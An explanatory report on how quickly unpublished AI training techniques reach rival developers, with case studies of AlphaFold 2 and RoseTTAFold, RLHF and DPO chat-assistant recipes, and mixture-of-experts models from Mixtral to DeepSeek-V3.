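# How Quickly Secret AI Training Techniques Reach Rival Developers

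## What counts as a secret technique, and how its spread is dated

A secret training technique is a method of building an AI model that its developer uses but does not publish. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading developers have many such techniques, and rivals have often had working versions of their own within months. The exact number of months is hard to settle because it depends on the starting date chosen and on how good the rival's version has to be before it counts.

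### What a developer can hide

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training finds good values for those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a short piece of text) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after every batch to reduce the errors. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself). One common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model towards answers that people prefer. Another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives it tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and strengthens whatever led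 to correct ones.

Both stages use computing power, or compute, which is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of the techniques worth hiding reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance, and the factor by which a technique reduces it is called its compute multiplier.

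A closed developer offers its best models only through its own service and withholds most training details and the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. OpenAI, for example, withheld the design of GPT-4. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The download reveals the network's design, because software needs it to run the model, but not how the developer trained the model. Open-weight developers also keep some information secret. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives the example of their data mixes, the proportions in which they combine different kinds of training text.

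A rival who is said to "have" a secret technique may have only the idea behind it, which leaks more easily than the recipe, the data or the engineering skill. The idea may fit in one sentence ("train the model by trial and error on problems a computer can mark"), and a product launch or a rumour can reveal it. The recipe is everything that makes the idea work, such as the order of the stages, the size of the network and the settings that keep a long run from failing. Anyone who has the idea can look for a recipe by experiment, but the experiments are expensive. Epoch AI observes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still spend much more on compute for experiments than on final training runs, so anything they learn from others has not removed their need to experiment. Data may be costly to collect or license, and a description of it is no substitute. Engineering skill is largely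 tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and can hardly pass on in writing, so it tends to spread when they change jobs.

### Four dates and three lags

Accounts of a secret technique often don't distinguish between four events: the developer first uses the method privately, the developer releases a product that depends on it, a publication or leak reveals the method, and someone else gets a version working. The fourth may happen well before the third.

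The internal lead is the time between a technique's first private use and the moment outsiders can learn of it. Outsiders seldom know when private use began, but Buck gives two rough cases. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, at least ten months after the project existed inside the company under the name Q*. Buck thinks competition has since pushed companies to release sooner, and his median guess is that working inside a leading company now gives about two and a half months of foresight. That estimate covers all information useful for AI safety, and Buck rates algorithms and architecture as historically the least important part.

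The reproduction lag is the time between a closed developer's first known use of a technique and a working version built by someone else. For many language models, the earliest date anyone can document is the product's release, so the calculated lag leaves out any time the developer used the technique internally before then and is too short. Part of any lag is also unrelated to secrecy, because a rival who understood a new model's methods on the day of release would still have to train its own model, which Epoch AI notes might take three months.

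The capability lag is the time one group's best model takes to match another's benchmark score, by any method. It is easier to measure because benchmark scores are mostly public, but it is less informative about secrets. A developer may know a technique but lack the compute to use it, or may match the scores without the technique through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In figures collected by Epoch AI, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, trained further on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while R1 itself scored 79.8%. A developer that only distilled would reproduce most of the behaviour without knowing how to produce it from scratch. Buck concludes that, because the makers of open-weight models probably distilled a good deal, the gap in scores understates how far behind their algorithms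 are.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

Few techniques have all of these dates. AlphaFold 2, a neural network that DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) built to predict protein shapes, has nearly all of them. It uses attention, a component from language processing that controls which parts of its input a network weighs against one another, although it is not a language model.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, tests how well entrants can predict that shape from the chain. Entrants work on proteins whose structures are not yet public, and the assessors know the entrants only by number. The earliest known use of AlphaFold 2 was in the fourteenth round, CASP14, which DeepMind entered between May and July 2020, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues,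 2021). By August the assessors were looking at the predictions of DeepMind's entry, "group 427". *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) recalls that one assessor remarked that the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. The public learned of the result on 30 November, when Kahn (2020) reported it in *Know when to fold ’em*.

DeepMind then spoke at the CASP14 conference and gave little away. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who worked on the same problem, complained in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the presentation "barely resembled a methods talk". Two years earlier DeepMind had described the first AlphaFold in enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results right away. This time, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network*,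 could list five points:

- The network worked from raw alignments (the sequences of related proteins, lined up position by position) and not from statistics computed on them.
- It used attention where earlier systems had used convolution, an operation that copes less well with amino acids far apart along the chain.
- It passed information back and forth between a representation of the sequence and a map of the distances between pairs of amino acids.
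- A further component, whose calculations respect rotation in space, refined the positions of the atoms.
- DeepMind had trained all of this together, from the input sequence to the final structure.

These ideas came without a published method, so Baek's group, based at the University of Washington, tried many ways of connecting the parts. It settled on its own design, RoseTTAFold, in which three representations exchange information instead of two. From 15 May 2021 RoseTTAFold ran in CAMEO, a continuous blind test of prediction servers, and outperformed every other server there over the next five weeks. The team's paper came out on 15 July, the same day as DeepMind's full account of AlphaFold 2.

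How close did it come? Epoch AI, reading the values off a chart, gives RoseTTAFold an average TM-score of 80.3 on the CASP14 proteins, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. The TM-score compares a predicted structure with the real one, with 100 for a perfect match on this scale, and according to *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction* it is more sensitive to overall shape than to local errors. (CASP's headline score is a different one, GDT_TS, on which AlphaFold 2 had a median of 92.4.)

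RoseTTAFold's ten-point shortfall was large relative to AlphaFold 2's lead over other systems. *Protein Structure Prediction*, a review of the field, gives CASP14 scores of 74 for the next-best group and 70 for the best automatic server. RoseTTAFold, itself automatic, therefore closed a little under 40% of the gap between the best rival group and AlphaFold 2, or about half the gap from the best server. UW Medicine's press release, *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, said the team had "largely" recreated DeepMind's performance, which is generous. Baek and colleagues suggest that the shortfall could be due to limited hardware, different design choices or DeepMind's use of more compute for each prediction. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 2 took only about twice as much compute as training RoseTTAFold, so differences in method probably explain some of the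 shortfall.

A stricter standard gives a later date. The OpenFold project wrote its own training code from DeepMind's paper. On proteins from the next CASP, *OpenProteinSet* reports a mean GDT_TS of 73.8 for the retrained network and 74.6 for AlphaFold 2, a difference well within the margin of error. The training data extend to December 2021, so training cannot have started before then. The retrained network was not wholly independent, because the team used DeepMind's released weights to generate part of the training data.

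| Counting from | RoseTTAFold in public test (15 May 2021) | RoseTTAFold paper (15 July 2021) | OpenFold run matching AlphaFold 2 (December 2021 or later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known use (May 2020) | about 12 months | about 14 months | at least 18 months |
| Public result (30 November 2020) | 5½ months | 7½ months | at least 12 months |
| Method published (15 July 2021) | 2 months *before* | same day | at least 4½ months |

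The usual figure of about seven months runs from the announcement to the paper. The reproduction lag, measured from first known use to first working version, is about a year. Both figures are correct, but the seven months should be compared only with lags for other techniques that start at the same event. The rival version, RoseTTAFold, did not force DeepMind to release its code. AlQuraishi, who reviewed the papers, writes in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that DeepMind had already planned this release well before RoseTTAFold appeared.

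In the same July 2021 post, AlQuraishi guessed that academic researchers would have needed at least five or six years to reach AlphaFold 2 by themselves, which would make half a year fast. The guess is rough (AlQuraishi had earlier said ten years, and a friend two), and RoseTTAFold did not fully match AlphaFold 2. Still, the five hints seem to have saved a great deal of time, together with the knowledge that the problem could be solved, which no developer can hide once it shows its results. Some hints were more useful than others. Outsiders thought the refinement of atoms in space was a major part of the system, but when DeepMind removed the geometric attention central to that step, accuracy hardly changed as long as the network could feed its output back in for further rounds, a feature that was not among the five hints.

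### What dated cases leave out

The time a technique takes to spread can be measured only if it gets out, so the data omit techniques that stayed inside one company. Outsiders can't count techniques whose existence they don't suspect. Suppose a developer had ten secret methods, and rivals rebuilt six within six months, while the other four are still exclusive after three years. A history of the known reproductions would give a lag of under six months, which would be badly wrong for the ten as a whole.

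Protein research now has a secret of the kind such histories miss. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, announced IsoDDE in a 27-page report that gives almost no detail on how to achieve similar results. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the company's president credits a combination of compute, data and algorithms. Outside scientists disagreed about whether private data had made much difference, so the type of secret is uncertain. BioAtlas' *open drug design engines*, an online catalogue, records that an open project, OpenDDE, had reported accuracy at IsoDDE's level by July 2026. The capability lag was thus about five months. Outsiders cannot give a reproduction lag because they cannot tell whether OpenDDE works the same way as IsoDDE.

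The opposite error is to mistake independent discovery for copying. Researchers at different companies read the same papers and run into the same bottlenecks, so they often reach an idea at about the same time. Buck reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, before DeepMind published them. If either company had released a model built on the rule a few months after DeepMind's paper, an outside observer would have recorded it as a quick copy.

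Other groups were also working on some of the ideas in RoseTTAFold. A team at Facebook had developed a network that reads raw alignments, apparently at the same time as DeepMind. Two academic groups, including AlQuraishi's, had already published models trained end to end from sequence to structure, and AlQuraishi's group had spent two years on refinement in three dimensions when DeepMind presented its version. RoseTTAFold still counts as a reproduction, mainly because its designers say they started from DeepMind's five points. Commercial developers have little reason to say this about a competitor's work. Without such a statement, outsiders often lack the best remaining evidence, which is either a dated record of work under way before the rival's announcement, suggesting independence, or an arbitrary detail of the original that reappears in the later version, suggesting copying.

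## The chat-assistant recipe, from InstructGPT and ChatGPT to open models

Developers who wanted to match ChatGPT had a published method to work from, whereas RoseTTAFold's designers had only five hints. OpenAI's researchers had described the training procedure in a paper almost nine months before the company released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI kept back its human feedback data, its newest pretrained models and much practical experience. The case shows how long followers take when the idea and much of the recipe are public but the data and the engineering skill are not.

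### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, was only pretrained. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more writing assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that does what the user asks.

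OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This training step is called supervised fine-tuning.

Next came the reward model, a separate network that scores answers as people would. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training minimises

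loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two answers score the same, the predicted chance that a person prefers y⁺ is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If y⁺ scores three points higher, the chance is 95% and the loss is 0.05.

The last step was reinforcement learning. On about 31,000 prompts from customers, the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the weights to increase

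r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

In this formula, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the supervised model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from that starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human taste, and training without it can lead to answers that score well but that people dislike.

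The paper also described two problems in training the reward model and how the team handled them. Shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit, so the team kept the pairs from each prompt together. Training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, so they used one with 6 billion.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. Fine-tuning the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. These results measure how much people liked the answers, not whether the small model knew as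 much as the large one. That distinction mattered a year later, when cheap imitations of ChatGPT appeared.

### ChatGPT and the followers of spring 2023

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as "a sibling model to InstructGPT". OpenAI said it used the same methods as for InstructGPT but collected data slightly differently, having trainers write both sides of conversations with the help of model suggestions and mixing these conversations with the InstructGPT data. ChatGPT was built on a newer pretrained model, which came from the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training in early 2022, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

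OpenAI itself was slow to put the full method into its products. In the week ChatGPT launched, VentureBeat reported, quoting a post from the data company Scale, that text-davinci-003, released two days before ChatGPT, used full RLHF, while its predecessor had used only supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly scored samples.

Rival closed assistants followed within four months. Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, after a few months of closed testing with partners, according to its *Introducing Claude* (2023). Google released Bard in the same few weeks, as The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) notes. These dates are weak evidence about whether either company copied OpenAI. Claude is better evidence of parallel work than of a secret getting out, because Anthropic's researchers had proposed language assistants as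 a subject for alignment research in 2021, in work that Ouyang and colleagues cite as concurrent with their own.

Open imitations appeared just as quickly and cost far less. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), published on 13 March, started from LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model that Meta had made available to researchers in late February. The team fine-tuned it for less than $600 on 52,000 demonstrations generated by an OpenAI model rather than written by contractors. In a preliminary evaluation on single requests, Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003. On 30 March, *Vicuna* (LMSYS, 2023) presented a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The training cost about $300. LMSYS put Vicuna's quality at more than 90% of ChatGPT's, but the judge was GPT-4, and the team called this a "fun and non-scientific evaluation".

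Neither team needed a reward model or reinforcement learning, because OpenAI had already used both to train the models whose outputs the two teams copied. Alpaca appeared less than three weeks after LLaMA, so its makers had probably been waiting mainly for a decent pretrained model.

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, collected its own human data. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) argued in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that good feedback data is expensive and often stays proprietary. In April they released 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed, although a small number of them wrote a large share of the messages. The release let outsiders train both an assistant and a reward model without copying anyone's outputs.

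### What the imitations had copied

Vicuna's 90% score encouraged a belief that closed models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of its output, mostly from conversations that users had shared. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal or better.

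Automatic tests gave a very different picture. Across the benchmarks for knowledge, coding and problem solving, broad imitation brought no improvement over the original LLaMA, and sometimes it did harm. The clearest figures come from Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
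| ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The imitation models also sounded authoritative in 98% of their answers, up from 57% for plain LLaMA, and crowd workers without expert knowledge missed their errors.

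The table's last row shows imitation working better than the paper's title suggests. Imitation aimed at one kind of question closed about a third of the gap for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger. Gudibande and colleagues also found that a larger base model improved results much more than further imitation data did. These findings are consistent with later successes such as the Qwen model that came close to DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics, which was larger than any model in the study and whose training concentrated on reasoning. The study tried only supervised learning on outputs that were easy to collect. It is therefore good evidence about broad imitation with weak models and easily collected data, but it doesn't establish a general limit on distillation.

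Its advice to companies still seems sound. A lead from a better pretrained model is hard to imitate. A company that adds private fine-tuning data to a model anyone can download is more exposed, because two groups with equally good pretrained models can easily copy each other's assistant behaviour.

### Llama 2-Chat pays the full price

Meta repeated the whole procedure, from pretraining to PPO. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, July 2023) describes 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 human comparisons. By comparison, OpenAI's 33,000 rankings would have given between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, many of them overlapping. Meta's team trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and used RLHF to train five successive versions of the chat model.

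Much of the paper records practical lessons. Data from different annotation vendors led to markedly different models. The reward model became less accurate as the chat model's answers changed, so each round needed new comparisons of answers from the newest version. The third version got worse at rhyming, and the team fixed this by returning the best answers from earlier rounds to the training data. Ouyang and colleagues had mentioned that the steps could be repeated, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised model, so a reader of their 2022 paper would have learned little about repeating them in practice.

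Llama 2-Chat was roughly level with ChatGPT in ordinary conversation. On about 4,000 prompts, human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter version 36% of the time, called a tie 31.5% of the time and otherwise preferred ChatGPT. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, and the pretrained Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-3.5 at coding, solving 29.9% of the problems in the HumanEval programming test against 48.1%. The comparison also used a version of ChatGPT from March 2023. By Llama 2's release that July, GPT-4 had been out for four months, and Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 2 was far behind it.

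### Direct preference optimisation removes two steps

While Meta was collecting comparisons, academics at Stanford found a way to do without the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective as InstructGPT, a high reward with a penalty for drifting. Mathematicians already knew what the best possible model for that objective looks like:

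π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best model thus takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to one and is far too expensive to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The reward-model loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels, and what remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

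loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

This loss replaces the separate score in the old loss with the language model's own probabilities. A developer can minimise it directly on a stored set of comparisons. Training makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, with the largest changes on pairs the model currently ranks wrongly.

DPO mostly saves engineering work. PPO requires the model to generate new answers throughout training, and Meta's team had to find a workaround when this generation at first slowed down about twentyfold. DPO avoids this problem. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. However, DPO still needs comparisons, and Rafailov and colleagues had tested it only on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

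Five months later, *Zephyr* (2023) applied DPO to Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, using preferences from a language model instead of people, which also removed the cost of human annotation. Zephyr and its successors don't quite fit the idea of a reproduction lag, because their makers replaced the difficult PPO step with DPO, a public method, and never had to recover OpenAI's practical skill with PPO.

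### Recipes that anyone can follow

Open-weight assistants were common by 2024, but their developers published little about how they made them. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) noted in *Tülu 3* that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data. Earlier open recipes such as Zephyr and their own Tülu 2 did well in chat tests but lagged in mathematics and in following precise instructions.

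The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released Tülu 3 in November 2024 with data, code, settings and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) for every stage. The recipe starts from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 and uses about 939,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, then 354,192 comparisons for DPO, which the team chose over more costly experiments with PPO. A final stage of reinforcement learning uses tasks with checkable answers. In the team's own tests, the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 72.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 76.2 after DPO, compared with 75.3 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 69.6 for GPT-4o mini. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 65.1, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 64.7. The comparison slightly favours Tülu, since the team had used those tests to guide development and the closed models' averages include a few estimated scores. Some of the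 training data also came from closed models. GPT-4o wrote mathematics problems and solutions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Python programs.

Tülu 3 left out pretraining, because Meta has not released Llama's training text. Other projects have since documented pretraining as well. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers every major stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with checkpoints, data mixtures and code. The fullest recipe so far is probably *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss project. In October the project released all its training datasets, including the preference data, along with the training code and the checkpoints after DPO and reinforcement learning. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) used such releases to study how models respond to different varieties of a language. It drew on checkpoints from before and after DPO for ten open models, nine of them from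 the Allen Institute.

A public recipe can also match a developer's own post-training of the same pretrained model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an eight-stage post-training recipe for GLM-4.5-Air, a model that Zhipu AI released in mid-2025. The recipe uses public and synthetic data, with no newly commissioned human annotation. The resulting model beats Zhipu's own assistant version on every reported benchmark except one for creative writing. The difference must come from post-training, since both versions share the same pretrained model, but the Rufus-Air team had another year of published research to draw on.

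### Three different lags

| What the follower had | Example | After the InstructGPT paper (March 2022) | After ChatGPT (30 November 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A look-alike | Alpaca, March 2023 | 12 months | 3½ months |
| A competitive closed assistant | Claude, March 2023 | 12 months | 3½ months |
| A competitive open-weight assistant | Llama 2-Chat, July 2023 | 16 months | 7½ months |
| A competitive assistant with fully documented post-training | Tülu 3, November 2024 | 32 months | 24 months |

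The two-year delay before Tülu 3 had more to do with companies' willingness to publish than with technical difficulty. Several companies could build a good assistant long before then but had no commercial reason to release their data. Llama 2-Chat's lag is the best estimate of how long the work itself took, and most of that work was pretraining a strong model and paying for more than a million human judgements. OpenAI's secrecy added some delay because Meta had to learn for itself how to run many rounds of RLHF, but a competitor with money could learn that in months.

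Every follower in the table came after ChatGPT, although the InstructGPT paper had been available since March 2022. This delay is harder to explain. Academics had no good downloadable model before LLaMA, which accounts for part of it, but Google and Meta could train their own. For them, the more useful information was perhaps how much the public wanted such an assistant, which the paper could not have shown and OpenAI revealed by launching ChatGPT.

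## Mixture-of-experts models after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without revealing the network's design. Leaked reports soon described it as a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Google researchers had been publishing papers on such models since 2017, so the idea was not secret. Even so, the first open-weight model of this kind that could compete with ChatGPT appeared nine months after GPT-4, and Meta released its first such model more than two years after GPT-4.

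### How the design saves compute

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes every token separately and holds most of the parameters. In an ordinary ("dense") model, each token uses all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward networks side by side, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, give the formula for Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B:

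y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ · Eᵢ(x), where G(x) = Softmax( TopK( x · W ) )

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Multiplying x by the learned matrix W gives one score per expert. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to minus infinity. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Every expert outside the top k gets a weight of zero, so the model can skip it.

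Mixtral has 32 layers with eight experts each and uses two experts per token. An expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336 numbers, which makes about 176 million parameters. The totals work out as follows:

| | Stored | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 45.1 billion | 11.3 billion |
| Attention and everything else | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Total | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion |

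The total is less than 8 × 7 = 56 billion because the experts share the attention parts.

A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter to process a token. Mixtral therefore needs about 26 billion operations, while a dense model of the same total size would need 93 billion. This saves compute but not memory, since the hardware must still hold all 46.7 billion parameters.

The router also has to spread the tokens around. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, found that it tends to settle on the same few experts. The imbalance reinforces itself, because the favoured experts get more training, improve faster and attract even more tokens. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, countered this with an extra term in the training loss:

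balancing loss = α · N · Σᵢ fᵢ · Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the term. If the router spreads tokens evenly across eight experts, the loss equals α. If it sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the loss is 8α. However, the term can push a token towards a less suitable expert.

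### What Google had published

In 2017, Shazeer's team, mostly at Google, built models with up to 137 billion parameters using an older type of neural network. They described two hardware problems that also troubled later developers. Chips work efficiently on large batches, but if each of b tokens goes to k of n experts, an expert receives only about kb/n of them. The experts are also on different chips, so tokens have to travel over connections that are far slower than the chips.

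*GShard* (2020) applied the mixture-of-experts design to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in a 600-billion-parameter translation model. In January 2021, Fedus and colleagues simplified the router to pick only one expert per token. They trained a model with more than a trillion parameters and released their code and weights. They wrote that complexity, communication overhead between chips, and unstable training had kept others from adopting the design.

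The best public evidence that the design worked for general language models came in December 2021. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presented a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters, of which each token used 96.6 billion. The model beat GPT-3 on average across 29 tests, for example by 62.7 to 56.9 when neither model saw worked examples. It used about half as much compute per token as GPT-3 and took about a third of the energy to train. Google's training data were also different, so the design doesn't account for all of these gains. The paper also explained how to handle training problems, such as by restarting from an earlier checkpoint after a large jump in the loss. Another study, *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021), appeared the same month, and a survey of the field, *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022), was out by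 September 2022.

### What OpenAI withheld and what leaked

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer pretrained on public and licensed data and then trained further with RLHF. It gives no details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI said it withheld them because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also said it planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

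*Switch Transformers* had three authors, and two of them, William Fedus and Barret Zoph, appear in the GPT-4 report's credits. OpenAI therefore employed people with first-hand experience of the design by the time it released GPT-4. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4 used the design, because the credits list both under post-training.

On 20 June 2023 George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, claimed that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a Meta engineer who co-founded the PyTorch software project, backed the claim the same day, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed*. Microsoft's head of AI for Bing had hinted at it the day before. The hosts of the podcast on which Hotz spoke called the GPT-4 discussion "mostly rumor" on the page for the episode, Latent Space's *Commoditizing the Petaflop*.

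On 10 July, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis published a more detailed account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). According to The Decoder's summary, *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), it described a model with about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of them in use at a time. The two leaks give different numbers of experts but nearly the same total, since 8 × 220 billion is 1.76 trillion and 16 × 111 billion is 1.78 trillion. Hotz may have had a garbled version of the same information, in which case the similar totals are not independent confirmation.

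The leaks later gained some support from Nvidia, which was in a position to know because it supplied the chips for much of the industry. At Nvidia's conference in March 2024, its chief executive showed a model labelled "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters. Many observers took this to be GPT-4, as Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) noted. However, the label didn't name GPT-4, and Nvidia could have taken the figure from the leaks.

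In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both as mixture-of-experts transformers. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion for each token, with four of 128 experts active in every layer. This is only indirect evidence about GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished pretraining three years earlier. The evidence as a whole makes it very likely that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model, but the exact figures still come only from leaks.

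### The open models from Mixtral to Kimi K3

Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023. Jiang and colleagues found that it matched or beat Meta's dense Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks with about a fifth of the active parameters. Its chat version scored 8.30 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 8.32 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Little in Mixtral's design was new. The team describes it as similar to GShard's, except that it has experts in every layer instead of every other layer and a simpler rule for choosing the second expert. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore credits Mixtral with showing that a conventional version could go from pretraining to practical use with open weights. Mistral also contributed code to vLLM, a public program for running language models, so others could serve Mixtral efficiently.

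DeepSeek changed the mixture-of-experts design. In *DeepSeekMoE* (January 2024), Dai, Deng and colleagues argued that a few large experts each have to learn too many unrelated things, and that several end up learning the same common knowledge. To make each expert more specialized, they split the experts into smaller ones and used more of them for each token. Choosing two of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing eight of 64 uses the same compute and allows about 4.4 billion. To reduce the duplication, they added shared experts that process every token, an idea they credit to work from 2022.

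A 16-billion-parameter model with both changes performed about as well as DeepSeek's own dense 7-billion-parameter model while using about 40% of the compute, a compute multiplier of roughly 2.5. Both models were trained on the same two trillion tokens. Part of the gain comes from using experts at all, but the changes also helped by themselves. In a smaller test, the new design matched a GShard-style model that had 1.5 times the expert parameters and compute.

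Databricks, an American data company, released DBRX in March 2024, and DeepSeek-V2 followed in May. In September the Allen Institute for AI released a small model, OLMoE, and published its weights, training data, code and logs (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024).

DeepSeek-V3 brought the finer experts to a much larger scale that December. DeepSeek (2024) reports 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and a new way of balancing the experts. Each expert has a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing the top eight. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The chosen experts' weights in the output still come from the original scores, so balancing interferes less with learning. DeepSeek calls this method "auxiliary-loss-free", though it kept a very small balancing loss to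 prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

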